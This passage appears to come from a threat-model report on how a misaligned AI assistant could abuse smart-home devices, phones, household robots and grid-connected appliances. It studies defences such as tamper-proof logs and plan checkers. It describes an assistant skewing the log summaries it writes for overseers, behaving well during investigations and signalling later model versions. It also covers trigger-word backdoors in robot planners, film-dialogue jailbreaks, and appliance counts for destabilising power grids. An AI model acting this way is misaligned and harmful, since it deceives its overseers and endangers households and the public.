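Even this attack relied partly on the cloud. The attacker needed an encryption key for the robot, and Unitree's servers gave it to anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. The attacker could then make the robot join a Wi-Fi network of their choice and exploit another flaw to gain root access. A compromised G1 could do the same to other G1s nearby, although Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room.

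He also found a route through the robot's AI chatbot service, which accepted uploaded files with almost no checks. That attack required access to the robot's local network.

An earlier Bluetooth flaw, which other researchers disclosed in September 2025, could be exploited without going through the cloud. Every G1 and several other Unitree models had the same built-in encryption key, according to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*. The researchers warned that an infected robot could automatically find and take over others in range, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

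How far such an attack could spread depends on how close together the robots are. In a warehouse with dozens of G1s, one robot might infect the next until all of them were compromised. In most towns the attack would stop at the first home, because the neighbours don't own a humanoid. An attack on cheaper devices could spread further, since an apartment building may contain hundreds of them within range of one another, and phones move with their owners. But the attacker would need a flaw that many of those devices shared.

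A flaw that works only at close range limits how far an attack can spread, but it can take longer to fix. By early August, Unitree had changed its servers so that they no longer released other owners' keys. The Bluetooth flaws were in the robots' software, and as of 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm any software release that fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

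### Rules that would have contained the flaws

The rule missing from the Shark vacuums was standard. AWS's *Amazon IoT policies overly permissive* says that a device should have access only to its own data and commands, with few exceptions. AWS automatically checks for rules that are too broad and rates their severity "Critical". A vendor can cover every vacuum with one rule that has a blank for the device's name. The broker fills in the name when a device connects, so a stolen certificate would expose only one vacuum.

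DJI needed the same restriction for its customers' logins. AWS advises limiting each device or user to a fixed set of topics, and a broker configured this way would have refused Azdoufal's request to see everyone's messages. Vendors can fix such rules on their servers without updating any devices. However, a rule that is too strict may cut customers off from working vacuums, so AWS recommends checking that devices can still connect.

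A rule can also fail because of how it is worded. Ceragioli and colleagues show that a device that can choose its own name may be able to include a wildcard in it, and the broker may then apply the rule to far more topics than its author intended. AWS's recommended version avoids this by requiring the name to match the device's certificate.

Automation rules that are reasonable one at a time can be unsafe together. Ceragioli and colleagues describe an imaginary office building in which a fire alarm unlocks the doors. Someone who took over the alarm button could open the doors without permission to send commands to the locks. The researchers built a tool that searches for such chains. The same problem could arise in a home where an assistant can't operate the lock directly but can trigger an automation that does.

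For the G1, the ownership check Unitree added in 2026 would have kept strangers from getting the key through Unitree's servers. The Bluetooth connection also needed to reject devices that had not paired with the robot. Giving each robot its own key would have limited the 2025 flaw. Boston Dynamics does this with its robot dog Spot, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026).

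Some households avoid a vendor's broker by running home automation software on their own computer. *Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (2026) compares MQTT with direct connections between that computer and each device. With direct connections, a stolen key can expose only one device, provided the owner has given each device a different key.

None of these rules would restrict a vendor's own servers, which need access to every device to run the service. If a vendor gave a misaligned assistant control of those servers, its commands would pass the same checks as the vendor's own.

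## What devices report about people and about the assistant

The connection that carries commands to a thermostat also carries data back to the vendor. A misaligned assistant could use that data to learn about people, and the vendor could use it to learn about the assistant. How much either could learn depends on what the device sends, how long the vendor keeps it and who can read it.

### From the microphone to the archive

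A smart speaker's microphone is normally on all the time, but most of what it picks up stays in the speaker. Software on the device compares incoming sound with the pattern of a wake word such as "Alexa". According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the speaker neither stores nor sends audio until it detects that word or someone presses a button. It then lights up and streams the request to Amazon's servers, including a fraction of a second from before the wake word. Speakers sometimes mistake another sound for the wake word, so the servers check the audio for it again, according to the British version of the page, *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy*. A false detection therefore sends a little audio out of the home before the servers check it.

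Google's speakers work similarly. Google's *Data security and privacy on devices that work with Assistant* says that a device in standby examines a few seconds of sound at a time and sends none of it to Google unless it detects a phrase such as "Hey Google".

An assistant in a data centre therefore receives only the audio that follows a wake word or a sound mistaken for one, though it may be able to prolong the recording. Amazon's speakers stop streaming audio when Alexa determines that the interaction is over. Follow Up Mode, which Amazon turns on when a customer joins Alexa+, lets people carry on without repeating the wake word. Google also keeps the microphone open briefly after some requests to Gemini for Home. A misaligned assistant could ask unnecessary questions to keep listening for longer. However, the speaker's light would stay on while it listened, and Echo speakers have a button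 that cuts the power to the microphones. To listen at other times, the assistant would probably have to change the speaker's software or find a flaw in it.

Some devices process more of their data themselves. Google's second-generation Nest Hub can track sleep with low-power radar and count coughs and snores. The sound stays on the device, which sends Google only a record of each event. Once the owner has set it up, the Nest Hub Max can recognise faces without sending images to Google. Even these reduced records may show when someone sleeps badly, and a thermostat's motion sensor can show when a home is empty.

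Amazon used to let some customers keep the audio of their requests at home. The option covered the latest Echo Dot and two Echo Show displays in the United States, according to Gizmodo. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that Amazon withdrew it on 28 March 2025 and told customers that its new AI features relied on the processing power of its cloud. In WashU's *How Alexa is listening*, a university expert agrees that speakers can't run large AI models, but says there are more private ways to use them. Alexa customers now have to upload their recordings, though they can refuse to have them stored.

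The table compares Amazon's terms with those in Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* and *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers Gemini on phones.

| | Alexa | Gemini for Home | Gemini on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal storage | Until the customer deletes it, or 3 or 18 months if they choose | 18 months | 18 months |
| Strictest setting | No saved recordings, but transcripts for 30 days after a chat's last request | Up to 24 hours | 72 hours |
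| Training | Amazon trains models on customers' interactions | Google trains models on saved activity, but on recordings only with separate consent | Google trains models on saved chats, but on audio only with separate consent |

The strictest settings disable some features. Alexa can no longer recognise who is speaking if the customer refuses to save recordings. On a phone, turning off Gemini's activity setting disconnects Gemini from Google's email and documents, although it can still use the phone's calling and messaging apps.

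A phone assistant can collect far more than a speaker. Google lists call and message logs, contacts, installed apps and the contents of the screen among the data its assistant can collect. When Gemini operates another app for the user, it takes screenshots that may include anything visible in that app. If the activity setting is on, trained reviewers look at screenshots to improve Google's services. Sullivan (2026) writes in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that Siri now has deep access to data that Apple had walled off for years.

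Some data remains after a user deletes their history. Amazon may keep records of what Alexa did and which products the customer searched for, as well as any models it has already trained on the data. Google keeps phone chats for up to three years if human reviewers have read them. A Nest thermostat keeps sending data after its owner deletes the account, unless someone disconnects it from the Wi-Fi.

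Vendors have also broken the rules on storage and access. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million for keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely, according to TechRepublic's *Do You Hear What I Hear?*. Its camera company, Ring, had to pay $5.8 million the same year after an investigation found that employees and contractors had unrestricted access to customers' private videos. An AI agent with the same access could have searched the videos much faster than people could.

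### A humanoid that reports every five minutes

The owner of a Unitree G1, the humanoid robot with the Bluetooth flaws, seems to have fewer choices. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, a study for the robot security company Alias Robotics, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took a G1 apart, copied its files and watched its network traffic. Because the robot encrypts what it sends, he captured the data inside the robot just before encryption, for ten minutes on 9 September 2025.

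The robot reported its condition to a server every 300 seconds. Each report was about 4.5 kB and covered the battery, the tilt of the body, the position of each joint motor, the programs running and the load on the computer. A connection to a second server handled software updates. The robot connected within five seconds of starting up and reconnected after any interruption. Mayoral-Vilches places both servers in China's network infrastructure. He found no privacy policy, no request for consent and no way to opt out.

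It is less clear whether the robot also sent sound and pictures. The full report's abstract says it did, but in *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter account of the work, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) say their limited inspection could not confirm this. They did find that the microphones, camera and laser scanner fed continuous data streams inside the robot, and that the robot had software for sending video to the cloud. They reported their findings to the manufacturer before publishing.

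The amount of traffic supports the more cautious account. The robot sent the two servers 214,679 bytes in ten minutes, an average of about 2.9 kbit/s. Intelligible speech can be compressed to about 16 kbit/s, so even if all the traffic had been audio, it would have contained less than two minutes of speech. The study also gives rates of 1.03 and 0.39 Mbit/s, but these may describe short bursts, since ten minutes at 1.03 Mbit/s would have produced about 77 MB.

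Reports every 300 seconds would account for less than 14 kB of the capture, so most of the traffic was something else and remains unexplained. The totals also leave out a third server, which the robot's voice chat used. The capture lasted only ten minutes, and a longer one, with people talking to the robot, would be much more informative.

### How much data mass listening would produce

If ten million speakers streamed sound all day at 16 kbit/s, each would upload about 173 MB a day. Together they would upload about 1.7 PB a day, a constant 160 Gbit/s. The vendor's network engineers would almost certainly notice, and a customer whose router shows each device's data use might too. Traffic can also reveal much briefer listening. Gadget Hacks describes a study that tested smart speakers with 120 hours of video and found that accidental activations coincided with spikes in the data they sent.

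If each smart speaker instead sent a transcript of 10,000 words a day, at six bytes a word, that would be 60 kB per device and 0.6 TB for all ten million, nearly 3,000 times less than continuous audio. A device could also send audio only while someone was talking. Since 10,000 words take a little over an hour to say, that would be about 8 MB a day per device.

A transcript could easily be hidden in ordinary telemetry. A G1 sends about 1.3 MB of reports a day, so a 60 kB transcript would add less than 5%, and encryption would prevent the owner from distinguishing it from the telemetry. Normal traffic is therefore good evidence that a speaker isn't streaming sound all day, but very weak evidence that it isn't transcribing conversations.

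The device would need its own speech recognition to transcribe speech locally. Phones have it, and Amazon's former option for local voice processing suggests that some Echo models could do this too. Investigators would do better to look for unexpected transcription software on the device than to watch its traffic. Looking for software would not help if the assistant used only what people had chosen to tell it, because those requests reach the data centre anyway.

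### Learning about people and about its own future

A misaligned assistant would probably learn the most about people from their phones. It might use call logs, messages and the screen to work out whom a phone's owner trusts and when they are short of money. Devices around the home could also reveal when the owner sleeps and who visits. With service-level access, the assistant could search millions of households for people who mattered to its plans, such as a vendor's engineers or a government official.

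The assistant might also want to know whether anyone was investigating it or planning to replace it. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had a similar motive, since they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. One email to an engineer at the vendor could reveal an investigation or a planned replacement, and an email is too little data for traffic measurements to show that the assistant had read it. Customers might provide hints by asking how to switch to a competitor or saying that a friend's assistant had been behaving oddly. If the assistant had access to the vendor's own systems, it could look for new test accounts or a sudden increase in the logging of its actions.

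An assistant that knew about an investigation could behave well until it ended. It might even be able to warn later versions by leaving information in its replies, because Google collects transcripts from Gemini for Home that include those replies and uses them to improve its models. This would be slow and unreliable, since the assistant would not know which transcripts Google would use or what a new model would learn from them. These possibilities are inferred from what the data contains, not from any recorded behaviour of a home assistant.

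### How the vendor watches the assistant

Vendors also need telemetry to find out whether an assistant is behaving properly. According to Google's phone notice, the company collects information about the steps its technology takes to answer a request, including "model thinking steps", along with interaction logs and crash reports. Amazon keeps records of Alexa's actions even after a customer deletes the conversation, which is bad for privacy but could help someone investigate why a door unlocked.

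People can read only a tiny part of this. Amazon says its human reviewers see an "extremely small sample" of interactions. If a service again has 100 incidents of misuse among 100 million daily requests, reviewers who read 10,000 random requests a day would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of that day's incidents. They would need about 70 days for an even chance of seeing one. A vendor therefore has a strong reason to let an AI model read the logs and pass whatever looks suspicious to human reviewers.

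If that model is the misaligned assistant, or shares its weights, it can influence what the vendor sees without forging anything. It could describe an unlocked door as something the customer requested, group the incident with thousands of ordinary faults, or leave it out because the summary had to be short. An engineer who read a plausible summary would have little reason to open the original log. Models sometimes do more than omit details, as METR found when it examined the OpenAI agents' records of their own work.

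Complaints may pass through the assistant too. Alexa customers can report a problem by saying "Alexa, report an issue", which a misaligned assistant could pretend to misunderstand. The Alexa app's thumbs-down button would be safer if it sent the complaint without involving the model.

A device's own reports could expose a false summary, but only if the assistant can't falsify them too. In another part of the G1 study, Mayoral-Vilches ran an AI agent on the robot's computer and had it look for weaknesses in Unitree's servers. The agent found a private key that any program on the robot could read. Someone with this key might be able to log in to the servers and send false information about the robot's condition. The researchers did not exploit this, so it is unknown whether the servers would have accepted the false reports. Although the agent was doing what the researchers had asked, the experiment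 suggests that a vendor shouldn't treat a device's reports as independent evidence when the assistant runs on the same computer.

### Protecting people's data and the vendor's records

Processing data on the device keeps that data out of the vendor's archive, so an assistant with service-level access has less to search. This offers little protection from an assistant that runs on the device. A phone assistant, for example, can read its owner's messages even if they are never uploaded.

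Collecting less data helps in both cases. Google, for example, stores the location of a phone request only as an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. An assistant could use that area to find a nearby restaurant, but not a particular house. The protection is limited because Google may also use the home address in the customer's account.

Apple's answer for requests that a phone can't handle is Private Cloud Compute, a system for processing personal data on servers without keeping it. Siri does simple tasks on the phone and sends moderately complex ones to Apple's servers, according to The Next Web (2026). The most demanding go to Google's data centres, where Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the same five requirements apply:

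- **Stateless computation:** the servers use personal data only to answer the request and then discard it.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** technical barriers protect the data, so users don't have to rely on a promise.
- **No privileged runtime access:** staff have no special way to see the data while the servers are working.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker can't single out one user's requests without attacking the whole system.
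- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

Apple devices trust only server software that Apple has approved. At Google's data centres, Apple also keeps a ledger of every machine in the system, to which it can add entries but not change old ones. Researchers can run the server software on a Mac and look for faults, as MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) explains. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one of its researchers received $150,000 for a flaw in Private Cloud Compute. Without outside access, this flaw might have lasted longer.

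Private Cloud Compute would make it hard for a misaligned assistant to accumulate personal data on the servers, but it would not stop the assistant from misusing what it read while answering a request. Researchers also cannot determine a model's aims by inspecting the server software. The system also makes oversight harder, because if the servers discard each request, Apple has little to examine when someone later complains about what Siri did. As a compromise, the phone could keep a record that Siri could not edit and that the owner could choose to share.

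The most direct protection against filtered telemetry is a raw log that the assistant can't change. The software around the model would record every tool call before any model summarised it, and send the record to storage that accepts new entries but not edits. Each entry could contain a fingerprint of the previous entry, so that removing or altering one would leave a visible break. Storage would be cheap, since 100 million calls a day at 1 kB each would take up 100 GB. The log would need only the time, account, device and command, not the conversation, though a list of when a family locks its door is still sensitive.

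When commands pass through a separate device maker, the maker's records would be a useful check on the assistant vendor's log. If a lock's maker received a command that is missing from the vendor's log, something probably bypassed the logging. Neither log would record why the model sent a command, or any harm it did only by talking.

Somebody also has to read the logs, and for a large service that will usually be another AI model. A model from a different developer would be less likely to share the assistant's faults. The vendor could test the model by planting fake incidents in the logs and counting how many it reports. This test would work well for detecting a careless model, but a misaligned model that could recognise the fakes might report all of them and still hide the real incidents.

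## What devices can do in one home and in many at once

An assistant with user-level access can do roughly what the household has allowed it to do, such as order groceries, send messages or unlock the front door. Misuse of that access is more serious when it does more harm or is harder to undo. The table ranks common actions on both measures, from least to most serious. The order is a judgement and would differ between homes, since turning off the heating in January is a nuisance to a student but a danger to a frail ninety-year-old.

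| Action | Serious but plausible harm | Can somebody undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying something | Wasted money | Usually, by cancelling or returning it |
| Changing the heating | Illness, frozen pipes | Within minutes if someone notices, but the damage may last |
| Sending a message or making a call | A broken friendship, a lost job | Only partly, because the other person has already read or heard it |
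| Unlocking a door or opening a window | Burglary or assault | The door is easy to lock again, but the crime may be permanent |
| Using a login code | Loss of savings or of an email account | Sometimes, after days or weeks |
| Moving objects with a robot | Fire, poisoning or injury | Often not |

Some home devices have limits that an assistant can't change. Boilers and electric heaters usually have a cut-out that switches them off if they overheat, whatever the thermostat setting, and most smart locks open by hand from the inside. Unlocking a door harms a household only if someone comes in, so an assistant that wanted to do harm this way would need an accomplice or an intruder who happened to try the door. But a model can operate these kinds of devices. Researchers who hid instructions in calendar invitations got Google's Gemini to open a home's windows and switch on its boiler.

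### What a phone can do in its owner's name

Few homes have a robot that can pick things up, but nearly every adult carries a phone. A phone's actuators can do little more than buzz, light up and make noise. The phone matters because banks, email companies and government offices treat it as evidence of who someone is.

When a customer logs in to a bank from a new computer, the bank may text a code to the customer's phone, because a thief who knows the password probably doesn't have the phone. The same phone usually receives the customer's email, and many companies email a password reset link to anyone who has forgotten their password. The password and the code are supposed to be separate obstacles, but an assistant that can read both emails and text messages might get past both.

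Unlike a misused door lock, which affects one house, a misused email account can affect every other account that relies on it. Recovering an account can also be difficult, because the company may ask the owner to prove their identity with the same phone or email address that the assistant has been misusing. A bank may refund stolen money, but it might hesitate if its records show that the correct code was entered on the customer's usual phone in their usual location.

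An assistant with access to a phone can also send messages that appear to come from its owner. A friend has little reason to doubt who wrote a text from a familiar number, and an employer may accept a resignation sent by email.

Some checks are much harder for an assistant to pass. Many banking apps require a fingerprint or a face, which the phone compares with a record stored in protected hardware. An assistant can't supply a fingerprint, but it could ask for one when the owner expects to approve something else. Codes sent by text lack this protection, and an assistant with access to messages can read them. The risk from a phone assistant therefore depends heavily on whether it can read messages and act in other apps, both of which vendors advertise as conveniences.

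### A hidden trigger in a kitchen robot

Robots could do worse physical harm than a phone, and researchers have tested whether AI models would help cause such harm. At a robotics conference in October 2026, a team from Binghamton University presented an attack on household robots, as DeGeurin (2026) reported in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*. The attack plants a hidden trigger in the robot's planning software, which turns a request into a list of steps. For a sliced apple, the steps include finding the apple, putting it on the cutting board and picking up a knife.

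Robot makers often keep a large general model on a central server and adapt it to their robot with a small set of extra numbers called a soft prompt. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) tampered only with the soft prompt. They trained it on examples of household tasks, some of which paired a trigger word with a harmful plan. The large model was unchanged, so a vendor that inspected only that model would have found nothing wrong.

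The researchers tested this on seven language models, using two trigger words for each. When a trigger was present, the planner produced every step of the harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of tests. Without one, it behaved normally at least 99.4% of the time. The researchers also ran plans for six simple chores, such as petting a cat, in a simulated home. All five models tested there did slightly better on average with the tampered soft prompt than with a clean one, so checking how well the robot did its chores would not have exposed the attack.

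Finally, the team used a real robot arm on a wheeled base, with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand on a table. They asked it to serve an apple and included the trigger, a meaningless word, in the request. The robot put the apple on a board, picked up the knife and cut at the hand.

In this study, the attackers supplied the aim, and they needed a way to tamper with the training. That is easier than it sounds because many robotics companies don't train their own language models, as Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, points out in *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, 2026). The study is useful for understanding misalignment because it shows that a planner can pass ordinary tests almost perfectly and still produce a harmful plan in a rare situation. Ordinary training might conceivably create such a flaw by accident, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

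*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a defence in which a second language model checks a plan for harmful steps before the robot carries it out. To test it, they wrote 91 harmful behaviours, covering fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, poisoning and the loss of important items, and scattered them among the steps of ordinary chores. Of the six models tested as judges, the best caught 95.5% of the harmful plans when reading each plan in one go, and the worst caught 50.7%.

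The models had the most trouble with lost items, probably because throwing away someone's keys looks like tidying up. In a demonstration, a robot put medicine in a box and later threw the box away. Neither step requires strength or speed, and each would look innocent on its own, but losing the medicine could kill a person who depended on it.

Checking plans one step at a time helped the weaker judges but made some of the better ones raise too many false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, the share of warnings that were correct fell from 93% to 69%. A household that received that many false alarms might soon switch the checker off. Newer models would probably do better, but the method assumes that the judge doesn't share the planner's faults.

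### Robots that do as someone asks

In *AI robots can go rogue* (2026), Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, describes a simpler way to manipulate robots. He writes that he and colleagues in the United States used only text to get a range of AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things. The robots refused blunt commands, such as to hit a person, but stopped refusing when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds of people as the best places for an explosive device.

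Barez calls this research recent, but the film trick seems to be older. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) attributes it to earlier work that he and his co-authors cited in a journal article that April. In 2024 a Penn team used an automated method called RoboPAIR to get past the safeguards of three systems, including a Unitree robot dog and a driving simulator, and Penn Engineering reported a success rate of 100%. These results are better evidence about the models of that time than about those of late 2026.

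*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, April 2026) argues that robots need safeguards that account for context. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb whoever asks, but a robot pouring hot water makes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on someone's hand, so it has to judge what is in the room. On this view, safety training for chatbots fails in robots because it teaches a model to recognise dangerous requests, and most dangerous requests to a robot sound ordinary.

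Newer evidence partly supports this. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on five unsafe tasks, using almost no trickery. One instruction was to stab "the thing that's not the bread" when a baby doll lay beside the loaf. The other four instructions sounded harmless. One of them was to put a can on a burner, but the can held compressed air. When a user named the objects and asked for written instructions, the models refused 73% of the time. When the models controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused only 18–25% of the time, depending on the control method.

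The researchers then ran 864 trials on a real robot with six of the models. The models refused in 18% of the 612 trials where they directed the position of the grippers, and in 41% of the 252 where they set the angle of each joint. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

Poor perception explains some of this. Two models described the doll as a bag, in one case a bag of food, and so had no reason to object to the knife. But missing information can't be the whole explanation. In one version of the simulation, the models received a list of the objects on the table, and they still never refused to heat the can, put a screwdriver in a toaster or put a power bank in water. In 21 of 22 trials on the real robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels of two cleaning products that are dangerous to mix, and in 18 of those it tried to pour them together. The models seem to know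 about such dangers when they write, but they often fail to use that knowledge when they act.

The percentages are rough, because each task had only one wording and stabbing a doll injures nobody, but the contrast between text and action is large enough to hold despite these limitations. Mythos 5 showed a similar mismatch between what it said and what it did in cybersecurity tests. A vendor that tests an assistant in conversation therefore doesn't learn much about what it will do when it controls a robot's arms.

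Lindahl (2025) reports another case from Carnegie Mellon University, where AI models overwhelmingly approved a command for a robot to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People gave the harmful instructions in all these experiments, and none of the robots is known to have had a harmful aim of its own. The experiments still undermine the hope that training a model not to hurt people would hold back a misaligned assistant, because that training often failed even in models with no apparent aim of doing harm.

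### What home robots can't do yet

Current robots would be unreliable tools for sabotage. A robot whose model mistakes a doll for a bag of food will also drop things, miss things and pick up the wrong object. The Binghamton planners, which used older and mostly small models, completed between 37% and 69% of their simple chores on average before anyone tampered with the planners. Those tests ran in a simulator, where objects don't slip.

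Impressive demonstrations can be misleading about what robots can do in a home. In 2026 a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. As Barez notes, it followed a mapped route in its own lane, with a support crew behind it. A home has stairs, pets and toys on the floor, and a map made the day before may not show where the toys are. Robot hands are improving, though. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 overview, describes robot arms that use scissors and prepare loose-leaf tea.

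A robot vacuum can't climb stairs, open a door or lift a cup, and anyone can stop it by picking it up. It could trip someone or push a cable out of place, but its camera and map are more useful to a misaligned assistant than its ability to move. A humanoid robot can do more, but it works for only a few hours on a charge, costs as much as a car and is easy to notice when it moves.

These limits will probably shrink faster than the weaknesses in the models' judgement, since companies are working hard on dexterity and customers will pay for it. Barez therefore wants safety measures that work even if the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends that language models not control actuators directly and that a person approve high-risk actions. Neither recommendation would have saved the medicine in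 the box unless someone had classed tidying as high-risk.

### Small harms in many homes

Service-level access would change the ranking, because harms too small to matter in one home can add up across many. If an assistant with ten million customers steered each of them into spending an unnecessary $2 a month, the total would be $240 million a year, and few customers would notice. The assistant's copies could do this without coordinating if they shared the same bias.

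Electricity is different because the effect depends on devices acting together. A power company wouldn't notice one heater switching on, but several million switching on at once could cause an emergency.

A power grid stores very little energy in its wires, so power stations must produce almost exactly what customers are using at every moment. Myrén, Afzal and Asplund (2025), in *The Dark Side of Flexibility*, explain that operators track this balance through the frequency of the alternating current, which in Europe should be 50 Hz. The frequency falls when customers use more than power stations produce, because the generators slow down, and rises when customers use less.

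The heavy spinning parts of the generators slow any change in frequency, since they release energy as they lose speed. The frequency reserve then responds automatically within seconds to stop the frequency drifting further. This reserve is generating capacity, battery power or adjustable demand that operators keep ready. If it isn't enough, automatic equipment disconnects some customers so that the rest can keep their power (load shedding). If the frequency still falls below 47.5 Hz, large power stations disconnect automatically to avoid damage, and the whole grid may collapse.

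In a load-altering attack, someone who controls many appliances changes their power consumption at the same time to upset the balance between electricity supply and demand. A misaligned assistant with service-level access could in principle do the same by sending heaters and car chargers the commands that customers use every day.

### How many appliances it would take

Adrian Dabrowski and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need power equal to between 2 and 3.5 times the frequency reserve to shift the frequency of the Continental European grid by 1 Hz, depending on how much electricity people were using at the time. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure*, by Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues (2026), reports this estimate. A fall to 49 Hz would start load shedding.

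The number of appliances follows from a short formula. Let *R* be the reserve, *k* the multiple of it that the attacker needs, *P* the power of one appliance, and *a* the fraction of appliances that are available, meaning that a command would really change what they consume. A heater that is already on can't be switched on again. The number needed is

*N* = (*k* × *R*) / (*P* × *a*).

European rules require a reserve of at least 3,000 MW. If each appliance uses 2 kW and half are available, each contributes 1 kW on average. An attacker would then need 6 million appliances to match twice the reserve, or 10.5 million to match 3.5 times the reserve. Grid operators raised the reserve to 3,450 MW for 2026, which increases both numbers by 15%. Car chargers are much more powerful than heaters, so an attacker would need fewer of them.

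| Appliance | Reserve | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kW heater, half available | 3,000 MW | 6 to 10.5 million |
| 2 kW heater, half available | 3,450 MW | 6.9 to 12.1 million |
| 11 kW car charger, half available | 3,450 MW | 1.3 to 2.2 million |

These figures are rough. Stoll and colleagues did not recalculate the multiples for the 2026 grid, which has a different mix of power stations from the one Dabrowski's team studied. The assumption that half the appliances are available is only illustrative and would be far too high for heaters in a mild October.

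In their own calculation for Germany, Stoll and colleagues found that shifting the grid's frequency by 1 Hz would take 1.0 to 1.8 million chargers if commands could change an 11 kW charger's consumption by only 6.8 kW. They estimated that about 1.2 million home chargers could be charging at once in April 2026, which is within that range. That estimate assumes that 80% of home chargers are in use together, an extreme case from a simulation in which all of them responded to the same electricity prices.

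Given the 80% figure, an assistant could cause trouble without any bad intention. To save its customers money, it might start every car charging in the same cheap hour. If one vendor's assistant served enough homes, this would create the kind of sudden demand that an attacker would try to cause.

Speakers and phones use little power themselves. If a smart speaker uses 3 W, ten million of them use 30 MW, less than 1% of the 2026 reserve. They matter because an assistant can use them, or the accounts behind them, to command heaters and chargers. The danger to a grid therefore depends less on the total number of Alexa devices than on how many customers on that grid have connected a powerful electrical appliance, which Amazon's totals don't show.

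### How well grids withstand a shock

Power grids already survive large accidents. In April 2023, a series of faults in Sweden disconnected power stations supplying 2,130 MW, and the grid frequency fell to 49.3 Hz within eight seconds. Reserves and emergency imports brought it back to 49.8 Hz without load shedding. Myrén and colleagues cite a forecast that all the flexible electrical equipment in Sweden, including batteries, heat pumps and car chargers, would total 1,747 MW in 2025. An attacker who controlled all of it could have caused a disturbance somewhat smaller than the 2023 accident.

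Myrén and colleagues nonetheless concluded that existing flexible equipment might be enough to disrupt the grid nationally. Their simulations included attacks more complicated than a single change in demand. The same forecast puts Swedish capacity at 8,000 MW by 2030, more than four times the 2025 figure.

In 2018 Soltan, Mittal and Poor warned in *BlackIoT* that a network of hijacked high-wattage appliances could disrupt a power grid. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in 2019 with *Not Everything Is Dark and Gloomy*. They simulated a large North American grid with its protective equipment and found that an attack could force load shedding or split the grid into parts, but that the protections contained much of the damage and the grid could withstand many attacks without a general blackout. Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Load Altering Attacks on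 Load Frequency Control*, likewise say that protections help prevent large blackouts but can't rule out local ones.

Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025), in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, used a model of Great Britain's grid released by the national grid operator, with a total demand of about 40 GW. They looked for the smallest sudden increase in demand that would bring the frequency down to 48.8 Hz, where British load shedding begins. Without batteries, it took about 1,027 MW, or 2.6% of demand. With 500 MW of batteries that responded automatically, it took about 1,541 MW.

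If each appliance draws 2 kW and half are available, that is roughly 1.0 million appliances without the batteries and 1.5 million with them. Britain's threshold is much lower than Continental Europe's because its grid is much smaller. Adding 400 MW of batteries raised the threshold by about 404 MW, and adding 600 MW raised it by about 605 MW. Maksud and Lakshminarayana also found that the grid coped better when demand rose in steps. They suggest building response delays into smart devices, which would be cheap and would hardly bother someone heating a bedroom.

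In the simulations where the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, load shedding cut 5% of demand and the frequency settled between about 49.4 and 49.9 Hz. This fits Huang's argument. Many homes would lose power, and people who depend on electrical medical equipment could be in danger, but there would be no nationwide blackout. The model is limited because it is based on plans from 2013 and treats the stabilising effect of each generator's spinning parts as constant. Batteries steady the grid when its operator controls them, but Myrén and colleagues count them among the devices that an attacker might take over.

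An attack on the grid would be an odd choice for a misaligned assistant. The attack would require service-level access to perhaps a million or more powerful appliances in one region, everyone would notice within minutes, and the assistant's own data centres run on electricity. The possibility deserves attention mainly because the commands are ordinary and the number of chargers is growing quickly.

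### Floods of internet traffic

Consumer devices can also overload websites. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, a criminal takes control of many devices and has them all send traffic to one target until it can't serve its real users. In October 2016, the Mirai network of hijacked cameras and other household devices attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach.

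Later floods were far larger. In October 2025 Microsoft's cloud service blocked a flood of 15.72 Tbit/s, then the largest it had seen, from more than 500,000 internet addresses. Microsoft traced it to Aisuru, a network of mostly home routers and cameras. Each address sent about 31 Mbit/s on average, which many home connections can handle without the owner noticing. Cloudflare, a company that filters such traffic, reported a flood of 31.4 Tbit/s before the end of that year.

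If each of the 673,816 Shark vacuums that seemed ready to accept a stranger's commands had sent 31 Mbit/s, their combined traffic would have been about 21 Tbit/s, enough for a large attack.

Speakers and phones matter much more for flooding a website with traffic than for disrupting the grid, because every one of them has an internet connection. A misaligned assistant could switch on a million heaters with the commands their makers provide, but no maker provides a command for flooding a website. For that, the assistant would have to run its own code on the devices, either by exploiting a flaw like Shark's or by gaining update-level access.

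## Companion robots and their influence on owners

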